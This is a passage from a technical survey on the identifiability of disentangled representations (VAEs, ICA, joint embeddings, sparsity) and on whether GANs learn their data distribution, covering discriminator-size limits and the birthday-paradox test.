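A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters, here $p$ and $g$, never produce the same data distribution. Almost no model is identifiable in this strict sense, because renumbering the factors leaves the data unchanged. Kivva and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition, in which a model is identifiable up to a class of changes if any two settings that produce the same data distribution differ only by a change in that class. For codes, this means that every model that fits the data distribution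 exactly has a code $\hat z=h(z)$, where $h$ belongs to a named class of maps. The table lists the common grades of identifiability, from strongest to weakest.

| What stays undetermined | Form of $h$ | What the code offers |
|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | $\hat z_i=\pm z_{\pi(i)}$ | Each coordinate is one factor |
| Order, scale and shift | $\hat z_i=a_i z_{\pi(i)}+b_i$ | Each coordinate is one factor in unknown units |
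| Order and a distortion of each factor | $\hat z_i=h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$ | Each coordinate is one factor on a warped scale |
| A linear map and a shift | $\hat z=Az+b$ | A linear probe can recover every factor, but single coordinates are mixtures |
| Any invertible map | $\hat z=h(z)$ | All the information is present, perhaps in a form that is hard to use |

Here $\pi$ is a reordering of the factors. Only the first three grades guarantee a disentangled code. Posterior collapse is worse than any of these grades, because the data then determine nothing about the code.

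### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose each image shows a disc whose horizontal position $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$y_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The density of $(z_1,z_2)$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder could receive $y$, rotate it back and draw the same disc. It would generate the same images with the same probabilities, but raising $y_1$ by 1 would change $z_1$ and $z_2$ by about 0.71 each, so the disc would both move and brighten. More images would not help us choose between the two descriptions. A person would call position and brightness the real factors, but that judgement relies on knowledge beyond the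 distribution of the images.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is not special to Gaussians. Take any $d>1$ independent factors with a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

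$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ at almost every } u.$$

Every new coordinate thus depends on every original factor.

We can build such a map by converting each factor to its percentile, replacing each percentile with the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotating these values, and converting back. For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the map with a 45-degree rotation sends $(0.8,\,0.5)$ to about $(0.72,\,0.28)$. Raising only the first factor to 0.9 gives about $(0.82,\,0.18)$, so both new coordinates change. The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, like the original factors.

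As with the disc, the decoder $g$ with factors $z$ and the decoder $g\circ f^{-1}$ with factors $f(z)$ produce identical data. A code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other, so a method that uses only the data cannot produce a disentangled code for both. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data, whereas supervised methods as simple as nearest neighbours are consistent in that limit.

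The theorem comes from independent component analysis, which tries to separate mixed signals, such as two voices picked up by two microphones, by assuming that the sources are independent. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, independence is enough to determine them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. Their discussion includes a construction that Darmois published in 1951, as Kivva and colleagues note. The construction replaces the first signal with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among the cases that share the same first value. The resulting coordinates are independent and uniform for any pair of continuous signals, so finding independent coordinates is no evidence of having found the sources. Locatello and colleagues add an explicit family of alternatives that mix every factor into every coordinate.

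The theorem rules out a method that disentangles every dataset with independent factors. It does not apply if we know that the true decoder belongs to a restricted class that excludes $g\circ f^{-1}$, or if the data include more than single unlabelled examples, such as pairs of video frames. It does not show that an entangled code is useless, since $f$ is invertible and loses no information. It also does not predict which of the equally good solutions training will reach. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires an inductive bias in the model, which selects one solution, and a matching structure in the data, which makes that solution the right one.

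### Twelve thousand trained models

Existing methods might already have had suitable biases, so Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the variational autoencoder. They trained each variant on seven datasets, with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same convolutional architecture and a ten-dimensional code. The datasets contain small images whose underlying factors are known. In dSprites, for example, a simple shape varies in size, orientation and position.

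Two of the methods, β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, limit the rate. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the overall distribution of codes $q(z)$ towards one with independent coordinates, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation,

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

which is zero exactly when the coordinates of the code are independent. But the entangled code $f(z)$ from the theorem also has independent coordinates, so this penalty cannot exclude it.

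The results were scored against the true factors using six measures of disentanglement. One of them, the mutual information gap, is the normalised difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative coordinates carry about each factor. For the rotated disc the gap is zero, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally informative about position. All the measures except modularity correlated with one another, though how strongly depended on the dataset.

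Most of the penalties act on codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, but users take the mean of that distribution as the code. As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation generally fell for the samples but rose for the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it penalises correlations between the means directly.

The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good setting with a bad seed often scored lower than a poor setting with a good seed.

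This matters more because Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. The reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose the settings that scored best with labels and applied them to a new seed. On the same dataset and measure, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly picked one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure changed too.

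Locatello and colleagues also tested the common claim that classifiers need fewer labels when they are trained on disentangled codes. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against the claim, because few of the models were well disentangled. Locatello and colleagues say other models might give a different result.

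The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extends the study to over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven measures, and reaches the same main conclusions. It adds that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

Some evidence points the other way. The 2020 commentary lists later studies that found disentangled codes useful for fairness, for abstract visual reasoning and on real robot data. It also mentions a 2019 method by Duan and colleagues that chooses models without labels, based on how stable their codes are across training runs. Stability would help if good runs resemble one another more than bad runs do. But runs can also produce similar codes because they share a bias that is wrong for the data. For example, linear autoencoders with unequal penalties consistently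 recover the principal axes, whether or not these are the underlying factors.

### Observing what changes the factors

One remedy is to observe an auxiliary variable $u$ with each data point, such as the time segment of a recording or the hospital that took a scan. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can make a variational autoencoder identifiable if the factors are independent given $u$ and their distributions vary enough with $u$.

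In the disc example, suppose that under a second condition the position has variance 4 while the brightness still has variance 1. The covariance of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is then $(1-4)/2=-1.5$, and each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is $-0.6$. A model that requires independence under both conditions therefore excludes the rotated code. If both variances had risen to 4, the correlation would still be zero and the rotation would remain undetected.

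The general argument compares conditions. If the decoder is invertible and adds no noise, then

$$\log p(x|u)-\log p(x|u_0)=\log p(z|u)-\log p(z|u_0),$$

because the term that accounts for the decoder's stretching of space is the same under $u$ and $u_0$ and cancels. The left-hand side depends only on the data. For independent Gaussian factors the right-hand side is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $z_i$ and the $z_i^2$. Comparing $2d+1$ conditions gives $2d$ such equations, and if the weights are varied enough we can solve for these $2d$ quantities up to a linear map. Ten factors thus require 21 conditions. The original theorem determines the decoder only up to certain nonlinear transformations, as Kivva and colleagues point out.

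Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that the same difference of log densities underlies several theorems that other researchers had proved separately. They also show that two models that agree under all observed conditions will agree under a new one if and only if the equations that link their factors under the observed conditions also hold under the new one. Whether the equations hold depends on what the model class assumes.

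An auxiliary variable is a form of supervision, though it is often easy to collect. It need not describe any of the factors, but someone has to record it, and the factors must be independent of each other given its value.

### Clusters nobody has labelled

Kivva and colleagues remove the need to observe $u$. They assume that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians with an unknown number of components, so the hidden component serves as the condition. They also assume that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the code space into regions and applies a linear map plus a shift in each. Networks with rectified linear units have this form. The table gives their main results, and the assumptions get stronger with each row.

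| Decoder | Prior | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise affine and weakly injective | Gaussian mixture | The distribution of the factors, up to an affine map |
| Piecewise affine, continuous and injective | Gaussian mixture | That distribution and the decoder, up to an affine map |
| Same | Factors also independent within each component, with distinct variance ratios | Both, up to order, scale and shift |
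| Same | Also a condition on how several hidden discrete variables affect the factors | Also the distribution of those discrete variables |

An affine map is a linear map plus a shift. A map is injective if no two codes give the same output. It is weakly injective, roughly, if this holds in at least some region and hardly any output comes from infinitely many codes. The condition on variance ratios requires that, for some pair of components, the ratio of the two variances is different for every factor. The disc satisfies it, with ratios of 4 and 1.

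The result in the first row relies on the density of a Gaussian mixture being analytic, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. In a region where only one affine piece of the decoder produces data, the data's density is an affinely transformed copy of the mixture's. Knowing the density exactly in that region therefore determines the whole mixture up to an affine map. This can fail without weak injectivity. With the decoder $|z|$, for example, equal narrow clusters at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$ give the same data as clusters at $-2$, $1$ and $3$, although no affine map turns one set into the other.

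Kivva and colleagues show that an injective piecewise affine decoder is identifiable up to a rotation when the prior is a single Gaussian, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. Restricting the decoder in this way therefore rules out nonlinear scrambling, but not the 45-degree rotation in the counterexample.

In 50 small simulated models, the true parameters were always the unique best fit. Kivva and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder with a clustered prior ten times on handwritten digits. The coordinates from different runs had a mean correlation of about 0.7 when matched one to one, and over 0.9 after a linear alignment. The runs therefore learned fairly similar codes, especially up to a linear map, but this doesn't show that the codes match any true factors of handwriting.

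*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) drops the requirements that the decoder be continuous and injective, and replaces them with conditions that break symmetries. The main condition is that no affine map except the identity leaves the mixture unchanged. A mixture of two equal clusters at $-1$ and $1$ violates this condition. If $S$ flips the sign of $z$ when $|z|>1$ and leaves $z$ unchanged otherwise, then $S(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. The decoders $g$ and $g\circ S$ therefore generate the same data, but no affine map relates their codes. Giving the clusters different weights removes the symmetry.

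Wu also requires that each affine piece have a boundary in data space where it alone starts or stops contributing, and that no two combinations of piece and cluster produce the same Gaussian. The data then determine the factor distribution and the decoder up to one affine map. Two unlabelled clusters are generally enough, whereas the older theorem needs $2d+1$ labelled conditions. However, Wu's theorem does not cover a compressed code for photographs, because it requires the code to have as many dimensions as the data.

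### Related views and time

Pairs of related inputs provide a different kind of information. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that prevents collapse by forcing the overall distribution of codes to be a standard Gaussian. They assume that the $N$ factors are independent standard Gaussians and that the second view has the factors

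$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let $h(z)$ be the code that the encoder gives to the data generated from $z$. If $h(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, then

$$\mathbb E\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2\ \ge\ 2(1-\rho)N,$$

with equality only if $h(z)=Qz$ for a rotation or reflection $Q$.

The proof uses Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian, to split each coordinate of the code into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. A part of degree $k$ has correlation $\rho^k$ between the two views. With $\rho=0.9$, a linear coordinate has correlation 0.9 and a purely quadratic one 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the views less similar and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, taking some standard background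 results as given.

They also prove a converse. If the factors are independent and both views have the same distribution, and if the second view adds independent noise to a function of the first, then linear recovery can be guaranteed only for Gaussian factors. In linear independent component analysis, by contrast, Gaussian sources are the ones that cannot be separated.

Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, show that the converse depends on the factors filling ordinary flat space. The direction from which a camera views an object, for example, is a point on a sphere. If the directions are uniform, the second view comes from a small random movement on the sphere, and training forces the codes to be uniform on a sphere too, the best code again equals the true direction up to a rotation or reflection. Nonlinear distortions are even easier to detect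 than in the Gaussian case. If the linear part has correlation 0.9 between views, the most correlated nonlinear part has correlation $0.9^3=0.729$ on an ordinary sphere, against 0.81 in the Gaussian case. But the user has to know the shape of the factor space in advance, and in their experiments a mismatched target distorted the code.

Many joint-embedding methods also learn to predict the code of the next input from the codes of past inputs. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, prove that such a method can recover the factors up to an affine map without assuming anything about their overall distribution. This is compatible with the converse of Klindt and colleagues because the objective is different. The learned codes must match the full distribution of the next state given the past. They assume that this distribution is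 Gaussian around the prediction, with the same covariance everywhere. A nonlinear code would stretch this noise by different amounts in different places. The proof also requires that the encoder be invertible on the data and that the predictions cover the whole factor space.

In a simulated two-dimensional system with nonlinear dynamics, a linear map between the code and the true position had an $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. Many practical predictive methods, including V-JEPA for video, avoid collapse by blocking the gradient through one of the two codes. Mikulasch and Zenke found that blocking the gradient recovered the same system only approximately.

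Because the true factors behind natural photographs are unknown, Klindt and colleagues trained linear probes for nine annotated properties of ImageNet pictures. The probes averaged 67.7% balanced accuracy on LeJEPA codes and 65.6% on those of DINOv2, a model trained on far more images. The theorem predicts that the factors should be linearly readable, but a code can reach these accuracies without matching the factors up to a rotation.

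### Sparse effects on the data

The LeJEPA theorem still leaves a rotation undetermined, so the learned coordinates could be position and brightness or 45-degree mixtures of the two. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the harm with the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that coordinate moves both objects.

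Zheng and colleagues' solution uses the set of measurements that each factor affects, which they call the factor's footprint. Suppose $z_1$ affects four measurements and $z_2$ affects only two of those four, for a total of six dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate generally affects all four measurements, for a total of eight. Zheng and colleagues prove that if all footprints differ and effects do not cancel by coincidence, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every factor up to order and sign.

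Earlier sparsity theorems excluded cases in which one footprint lies inside another, as happens when the lighting affects every pixel and an object affects only some. The new condition allows this. It fails only if two factors have identical footprints, and then no count of dependencies can separate them. (Sparsity also helps to identify dictionaries of features, which sparse autoencoders try to learn.)

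The method estimates locally how the data change with the code, then looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute effects. On encoders trained from rendered images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true factors, while principal component analysis and a standard method for independent component analysis left the factors mixed. On a version of dSprites where the encoder's code was not quite linear, it recovered the factors less completely, but still better than β-VAE and β-TCVAE did.

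The theorem may be hard to apply to photographs, because a factor's footprint includes every pixel the factor ever affects. If a cup can appear anywhere, its position, colour and size each have the whole image as their footprint. The practical method might still work, because it measures effects around individual images, where a cup covers only some pixels, but the theorem would not explain its success.

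### Finite data, imperfect training and wrong models

Nearly all of these theorems assume that we know the data distribution exactly, and this assumption can matter a lot. The argument for Gaussian mixtures, for example, reconstructs a whole density from its values on a small region, and tiny errors in those values can become enormous further away.

Wu gives a numerical example using a family of one-dimensional models, in which a parameter called the margin measures how far the mixture is from having a symmetry. A statistical test needs 29 data points to tell the true decoder from a competitor at a margin of 0.64, but 29,211 at a margin of 0.02. Wu proves that the symmetry conditions hold with probability 1 if the parameters are random and unconstrained, but this result gives no information about how large the margin will be.

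Flexible networks make the problem worse. Kivva and colleagues point out that their model class can approximate any data distribution, which is attractive for generating samples. But it can therefore also approximate both of the rival models in the impossibility theorem, $g$ with factors $z$ and $g\circ f^{-1}$ with factors $f(z)$. With enough affine pieces, the class contains two models whose data distributions are arbitrarily close but whose codes are entangled with each other. Their identifiability theorem implies that infinite data would distinguish these two models, but a finite dataset may not. Wu's stability result, that models with nearly equal data distributions have nearly equal decoders, avoids this only by fixing a limit on complexity and a minimum margin, and it gives no rate.

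Training adds its own error. Kivva and colleagues' theorems describe the maximum of the likelihood, whereas variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on it and may not reach even that maximum. For LeJEPA, Klindt and colleagues do bound the effect of imperfect training. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the codes have exactly the right covariance, then for some rotation or reflection $Q$,

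$$\mathbb E\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2\le D+D^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With two factors and $\rho=0.9$, a loss 4.5% above the minimum gives $D=0.1$ and an error of at most 0.11, compared with a total variance of 2. With 1,000 factors, the same 4.5% excess gives $D=50$ and a bound of 2,550. Two unrelated codes would differ by only 2,000, so the bound no longer shows that the code is close to a rotation of the factors. A related bound from Nicollier and colleagues still shows that the code is within 50 of some linear map of the factors, or 5% of the total variance, if the distribution of the codes matches the target exactly.

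Wrong assumptions about the factors can do more damage than a small training error. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian process, a linear map between angles and codes reached $R^2=0.95$. When the angles came from the arm's goal-directed movements, predicting the code from the angles never gave an $R^2$ above 0.50, although a linear probe on the code still recovered each angle with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 at the best frame spacing. These movements violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation mattered most. Klindt and colleagues argue that important factors are often sums of many small effects and so tend to be Gaussian, but they accept that observations alone cannot settle whether the factors are Gaussian.

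In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to allow for a wrong model. They start from theorems that divide the data into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent once we know the factors. This can fail in a chest X-ray, because how deeply the patient breathes in affects many regions of the image at once. The original theorems recover the factors from the eigenvalues of an operator computed from the data. Li and colleagues show that a violation of size $P$ shifts these eigenvalues by at most $\kappa P$, where $\kappa\ge1$ measures how sensitive the operator is. If $\kappa P$ is less than half the smallest gap between eigenvalues, neighbouring eigenvalues can't be confused, and the factors are still identifiable up to an invertible map. With a smallest gap of 0.2 and $\kappa=2$, for example, this requires $P$ to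 be below 0.05.

This exact result seems hard to use for continuous factors, because the eigenvalues then usually fill a continuous range with no gap. For larger violations, Li and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the violation, but computing that bound would require knowing how strongly the true process violates the assumption, which depends on the unobserved factors. Even in the best case, the result separates the factors from the noise but not from one another, unless the factors are also independent and have sparse effects.

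## Whether fooling a discriminator means learning the distribution

Most identifiability theorems assume that the model fits the data distribution exactly. With a GAN we cannot easily check the fit, because the generator provides samples but no likelihood. We can only observe that the samples look right and that the discriminator does little better than chance. Whether the generator has learned the distribution depends on the size of the discriminator and on which generators training could have produced.

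### Unlimited networks and data

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 proof covers the case where the discriminator can be any function and the data are unlimited. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the real and the generated data. At a point $x$, an output $D$ of the discriminator contributes $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ to the objective, which is largest at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} .$$

If real images are three times as dense as generated ones at some point, the best output there is 0.75. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives

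$$-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where $M$ is the equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}$ is 0 only if the distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ if they never produce the same outcome. A generator that minimises the objective has therefore learned the distribution.

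*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this depends on unlimited data. Suppose the real data are Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate. When $d$ is large, nearly every point has length close to 1, and two independent points are about 1.4 apart. If a generator memorises $m$ training points and outputs one of them at random, a fresh real point is almost certainly at least 1.2 away from all of them, unless $m$ grows exponentially with $d$. The Wasserstein distance between the generator and the real distribution is then at least 1.1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, although the generator matches its training set perfectly.

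Conversely, even a perfect generator would appear to have failed, because two separate samples of $m$ points from the same Gaussian are at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from each other. With a realistic number of examples, the distance between two samples therefore gives very little information about the Wasserstein distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions.

### What a limited discriminator measures

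Real training does not minimise either of these quantities, because a discriminator with $p$ weights can compute only some functions. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance as

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\left|\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,D(x)-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,D(x)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that the discriminator can compute. This is what a Wasserstein GAN minimises in practice, and the original objective has a similar counterpart.

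Arora and colleagues prove that, with on the order of $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each distribution, the neural net distance between the samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between the distributions, with high probability. A generator that nearly matches the training set by this measure therefore also nearly matches the whole distribution. But the same theorem implies that a sample of that size is within $\varepsilon$ of the distribution it came from. A generator that outputs only the $m$ images in such a sample, each equally often, will therefore fool every discriminator in the class almost completely, however diverse the real distribution is.

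The proof combines a concentration inequality with a finite list of representative discriminators. In a simple version, a discriminator's output lies between 0 and 1, its weights form a vector of length at most 1, and moving this vector by a distance $\delta$ changes any output by at most $L\delta$. The generator receives $m$ images drawn at random from the real distribution.

If we choose a discriminator before drawing the $m$ images, its outputs on them are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these outputs then differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$.

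There are infinitely many discriminators, so we cannot simply add up their failure probabilities. Instead we choose a net, a finite set of weight vectors such that every allowed vector lies within $\varepsilon/(4L)$ of one in the set. A net of $(12L/\varepsilon)^p$ vectors is enough. Replacing a discriminator with its nearest neighbour in the net changes each of the two averages by at most $\varepsilon/4$. If every discriminator in the net has an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$, every discriminator in the class therefore has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. By the union bound, this happens for some choice of images as soon as

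$$2\left(\frac{12L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p}e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(p\ln\frac{12L}{\varepsilon}+\ln 2\right).$$

The general theorem has an extra factor of $p$ inside the logarithm, which gives the order $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$.

For a discriminator with a million weights, $L=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires about 1.9 billion images, nearly 10,000 times the size of CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The theorem therefore shows that the diversity a discriminator can enforce grows at most roughly in proportion to its number of weights, but not that a discriminator of this size would overlook a generator with only 100,000 faces. More training data cannot remove this limit on diversity, because the generator is close to the true distribution itself, as measured by these discriminators. The $m$ images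 also need not come from the training set, so comparing them with the training images may not reveal the lack of diversity.

The failure depends on the distance being small but not exactly zero. In the limit of zero distance, even the functions that a single rectified linear unit can compute are enough to identify a distribution. Differences between such units approximate a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, and the probabilities on each side of every plane determine the distribution. However, training never reaches exactly zero, and a generator with limited diversity can come very close to it.

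One objection is that the memorising generator would have to be enormous. Storing $m$ pictures of $d$ numbers each takes about $md$ weights, many more than the discriminator has. In a related result with a more explicit size, Arora and colleagues prove that if networks with $p$ weights can produce any single image, a generator with about $p^2\log p/\varepsilon^2$ weights can keep every discriminator with $p$ weights close to guessing, whatever the real distribution. This generator consists of many small generators and a selector that uses one extra random number to switch on one at a time. It is still far larger than the discriminator, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a discriminator could force a generator smaller than itself to produce diverse images.

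A small neural net distance may be enough for producing pictures. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, images can look realistic to people even when the generator has not learned the distribution. But a generator can produce realistic images without the right variety, and someone who sees a few dozen samples is unlikely to notice that the generator can produce only 100,000 faces.

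### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, propose a way to estimate the number of distinct images without looking at all of them. In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday with a probability above 50%, although there are 366 possible dates. Similarly, if a generator produces $N$ images equally often, a sample of $s$ images contains a duplicate with probability of about

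$$1-e^{-s^2/2N} .$$

If duplicates appear in about half of all samples of size $s$, then $N$ is about $0.72\,s^2$. In the test, an automatic similarity measure selects the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, and a person checks whether any pair shows the same image twice. Near-duplicates count as duplicates, because a generator with continuous codes almost never repeats an image exactly.

Arora and Zhang applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA faces and on CIFAR-10. They tested DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN; MIX+DCGAN, which combines several DCGAN generators and discriminators; ALI, which also has an encoder; and the Stacked GAN, one of the best models for CIFAR-10 at the time.

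| Generator | Images in the dataset | Sample size with duplicates at least half of the time | Implied support size, $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 200,000 | about 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, faces | 200,000 | about 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 200,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 6,000 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats | 6,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 6,000 | 50 | 2,500 |

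Picking CelebA photographs at random would give an even chance of a duplicate in a sample of about 527. By this measure, DCGAN had less variety than its training set, and ALI had about five times as much as the training set. Even a million faces seems far too few, since faces vary in hair, expression, pose and lighting as well as in identity. The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had not merely copied their data. Copying is the more common worry with diffusion models.

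The results for MIX+DCGAN also show that a better quality score need not mean more variety. The Inception Score, which is computed with a trained classifier, is higher when images are easy to recognise and belong to many classes. In earlier CIFAR-10 experiments by Arora and colleagues, a mixture of five generators raised this score from 7.16 to 7.72, whereas a single DCGAN five times as large reached 7.34. On faces, the birthday test showed no difference in variety between DCGAN and a mixture of three. The comparison is indirect because the datasets and the numbers of components differ.

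Arora and Zhang tested how support size depends on discriminator size by training a series of DCGANs that differed only in the width of the discriminator. The widest discriminator had about 64 times as many weights as the narrowest. The estimated support size grew almost in proportion to discriminator size at first and then levelled off. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, but Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test, and a larger discriminator may also improve training in other ways.

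The test's main weakness is that duplicates can result from an uneven distribution as well as a small one. A generator that produces one particular image 10% of the time and never repeats any other would produce a duplicate in about 61% of samples of only 20. A single face making up 0.42% of the output would be enough to match the DCGAN result. In that case, samples of 640 would contain a duplicate about 75% of the time, whereas $N$ equally common faces would give about 83%. Arora and Zhang report 90% at that size, which fits the even distribution better but does not rule out a mixture of common and rare faces. Such unevenness would also be a failure to learn the distribution, though a different one from having a small support.

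The estimate also depends on what a person accepts as a duplicate, and a stricter judge would report a larger support. An automatic measure that misses similar pairs also inflates the estimate, so Arora and Zhang describe their figures as upper bounds. Samples from a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA were too blurred to judge, so we cannot use these results to compare GANs with variational autoencoders. On photographs of bedrooms, the most similar pairs from a DCGAN were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. The pattern appeared in 43 of 900 samples, and the rest contained no convincing duplicates.

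### An encoder that reads only noise

ALI and BiGAN add an encoder $E$ to the GAN in the hope of obtaining useful codes and also more variety. The discriminator then receives an image together with a code, and has to determine whether the pair is $(x,E(x))$, for a real image $x$, or $(G(z),z)$, for a random code $z$. The objective is

$$\min_{G,E}\ \max_D\ \left|\mathbb E_x\,\phi\big(D(x,E(x))\big)-\mathbb E_z\,\phi\big(D(G(z),z)\big)\right|,$$

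where $\phi$ is a fixed function such as a bounded version of the logarithm. If the two kinds of pair have exactly the same distribution, the images follow the data distribution and the code that belongs to each image is one that could have generated it. With unlimited networks and data, the objective therefore seems to guarantee both a good generator and a meaningful code.

Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, prove that this guarantee also fails for discriminators of limited size. The earlier argument does not carry over directly because it does not cover the encoder. A fair counterexample needs an encoder smaller than the discriminator, and nobody can write down a small network that extracts the meaningful content of photographs. The new proof instead uses an encoder that extracts no content.

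The construction assumes that each image contains a little random noise. Let $\tilde x$ be a clean image of $d$ values, let the code $z$ be a Gaussian vector of $k$ values, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and let $\tilde x\circledast z$ be the image after $z$ replaces $k$ evenly spaced values. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values, a code of 100 values replaces every 122nd value, less than 1% of the image.

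The encoder copies out the noise:

$$E(\tilde x\circledast z)=z .$$

This takes only $k$ nonzero weights, each equal to 1. The resulting codes have exactly the required Gaussian distribution but are independent of what the photograph shows, so no classifier could predict its contents from them.

The generator stores $m$ clean images $x_1^*,\dots,x_m^*$. It divides the space of codes into $m$ blocks of equal probability, finds the block $i(z)$ that contains $z$, and writes $z$ into the corresponding image:

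$$G(z)=x^*_{i(z)}\circledast z .$$

Each generated pair thus consists of a realistic image and the noise inside it, just as each real pair does. In generated pairs, however, codes from block 17, for example, always come with the same picture, while in real pairs they come with every possible picture. The discriminator has too few weights to store enough of these associations to detect the difference.

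The rest of the proof resembles the earlier one. Averaged over all random choices of the stored images, real and generated pairs have the same distribution. Replacing a single stored image affects only one of the $m$ blocks, so the average output of any fixed discriminator changes very little. A concentration inequality then shows that, for nearly every choice of images, this output is close to its average over all choices, and a net over the discriminators extends the result to the whole class. The proof requires $m$ to be of order $p\log^2(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ if the constants for smoothness and range are fixed. The generator's outputs also differ in their noise pixels, so $m$ counts only the different clean pictures it can produce.

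The explicit noise may seem artificial. Arora, Risteski and Zhang argue that ordinary photographs contain enough natural randomness for a small network to extract, but this requires an additional assumption about images, which they left out of the theorem. Encoding a new photograph $x$ and passing the code to the generator would expose the construction, because the output $G(E(x))$ is one of the stored pictures and is usually unrelated to $x$. The training objective does not include this check.

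The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Codes from trained BiGAN encoders are far more useful for classifying images than pure noise could be, so training evidently does not end at such a solution. Something other than a low objective value must explain this, such as the architecture or the path the optimiser takes. ALI's result in the birthday test suggests that an encoder can increase the variety of generated samples in practice, although the objective does not guarantee it.

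### Fooling every discriminator of practical size

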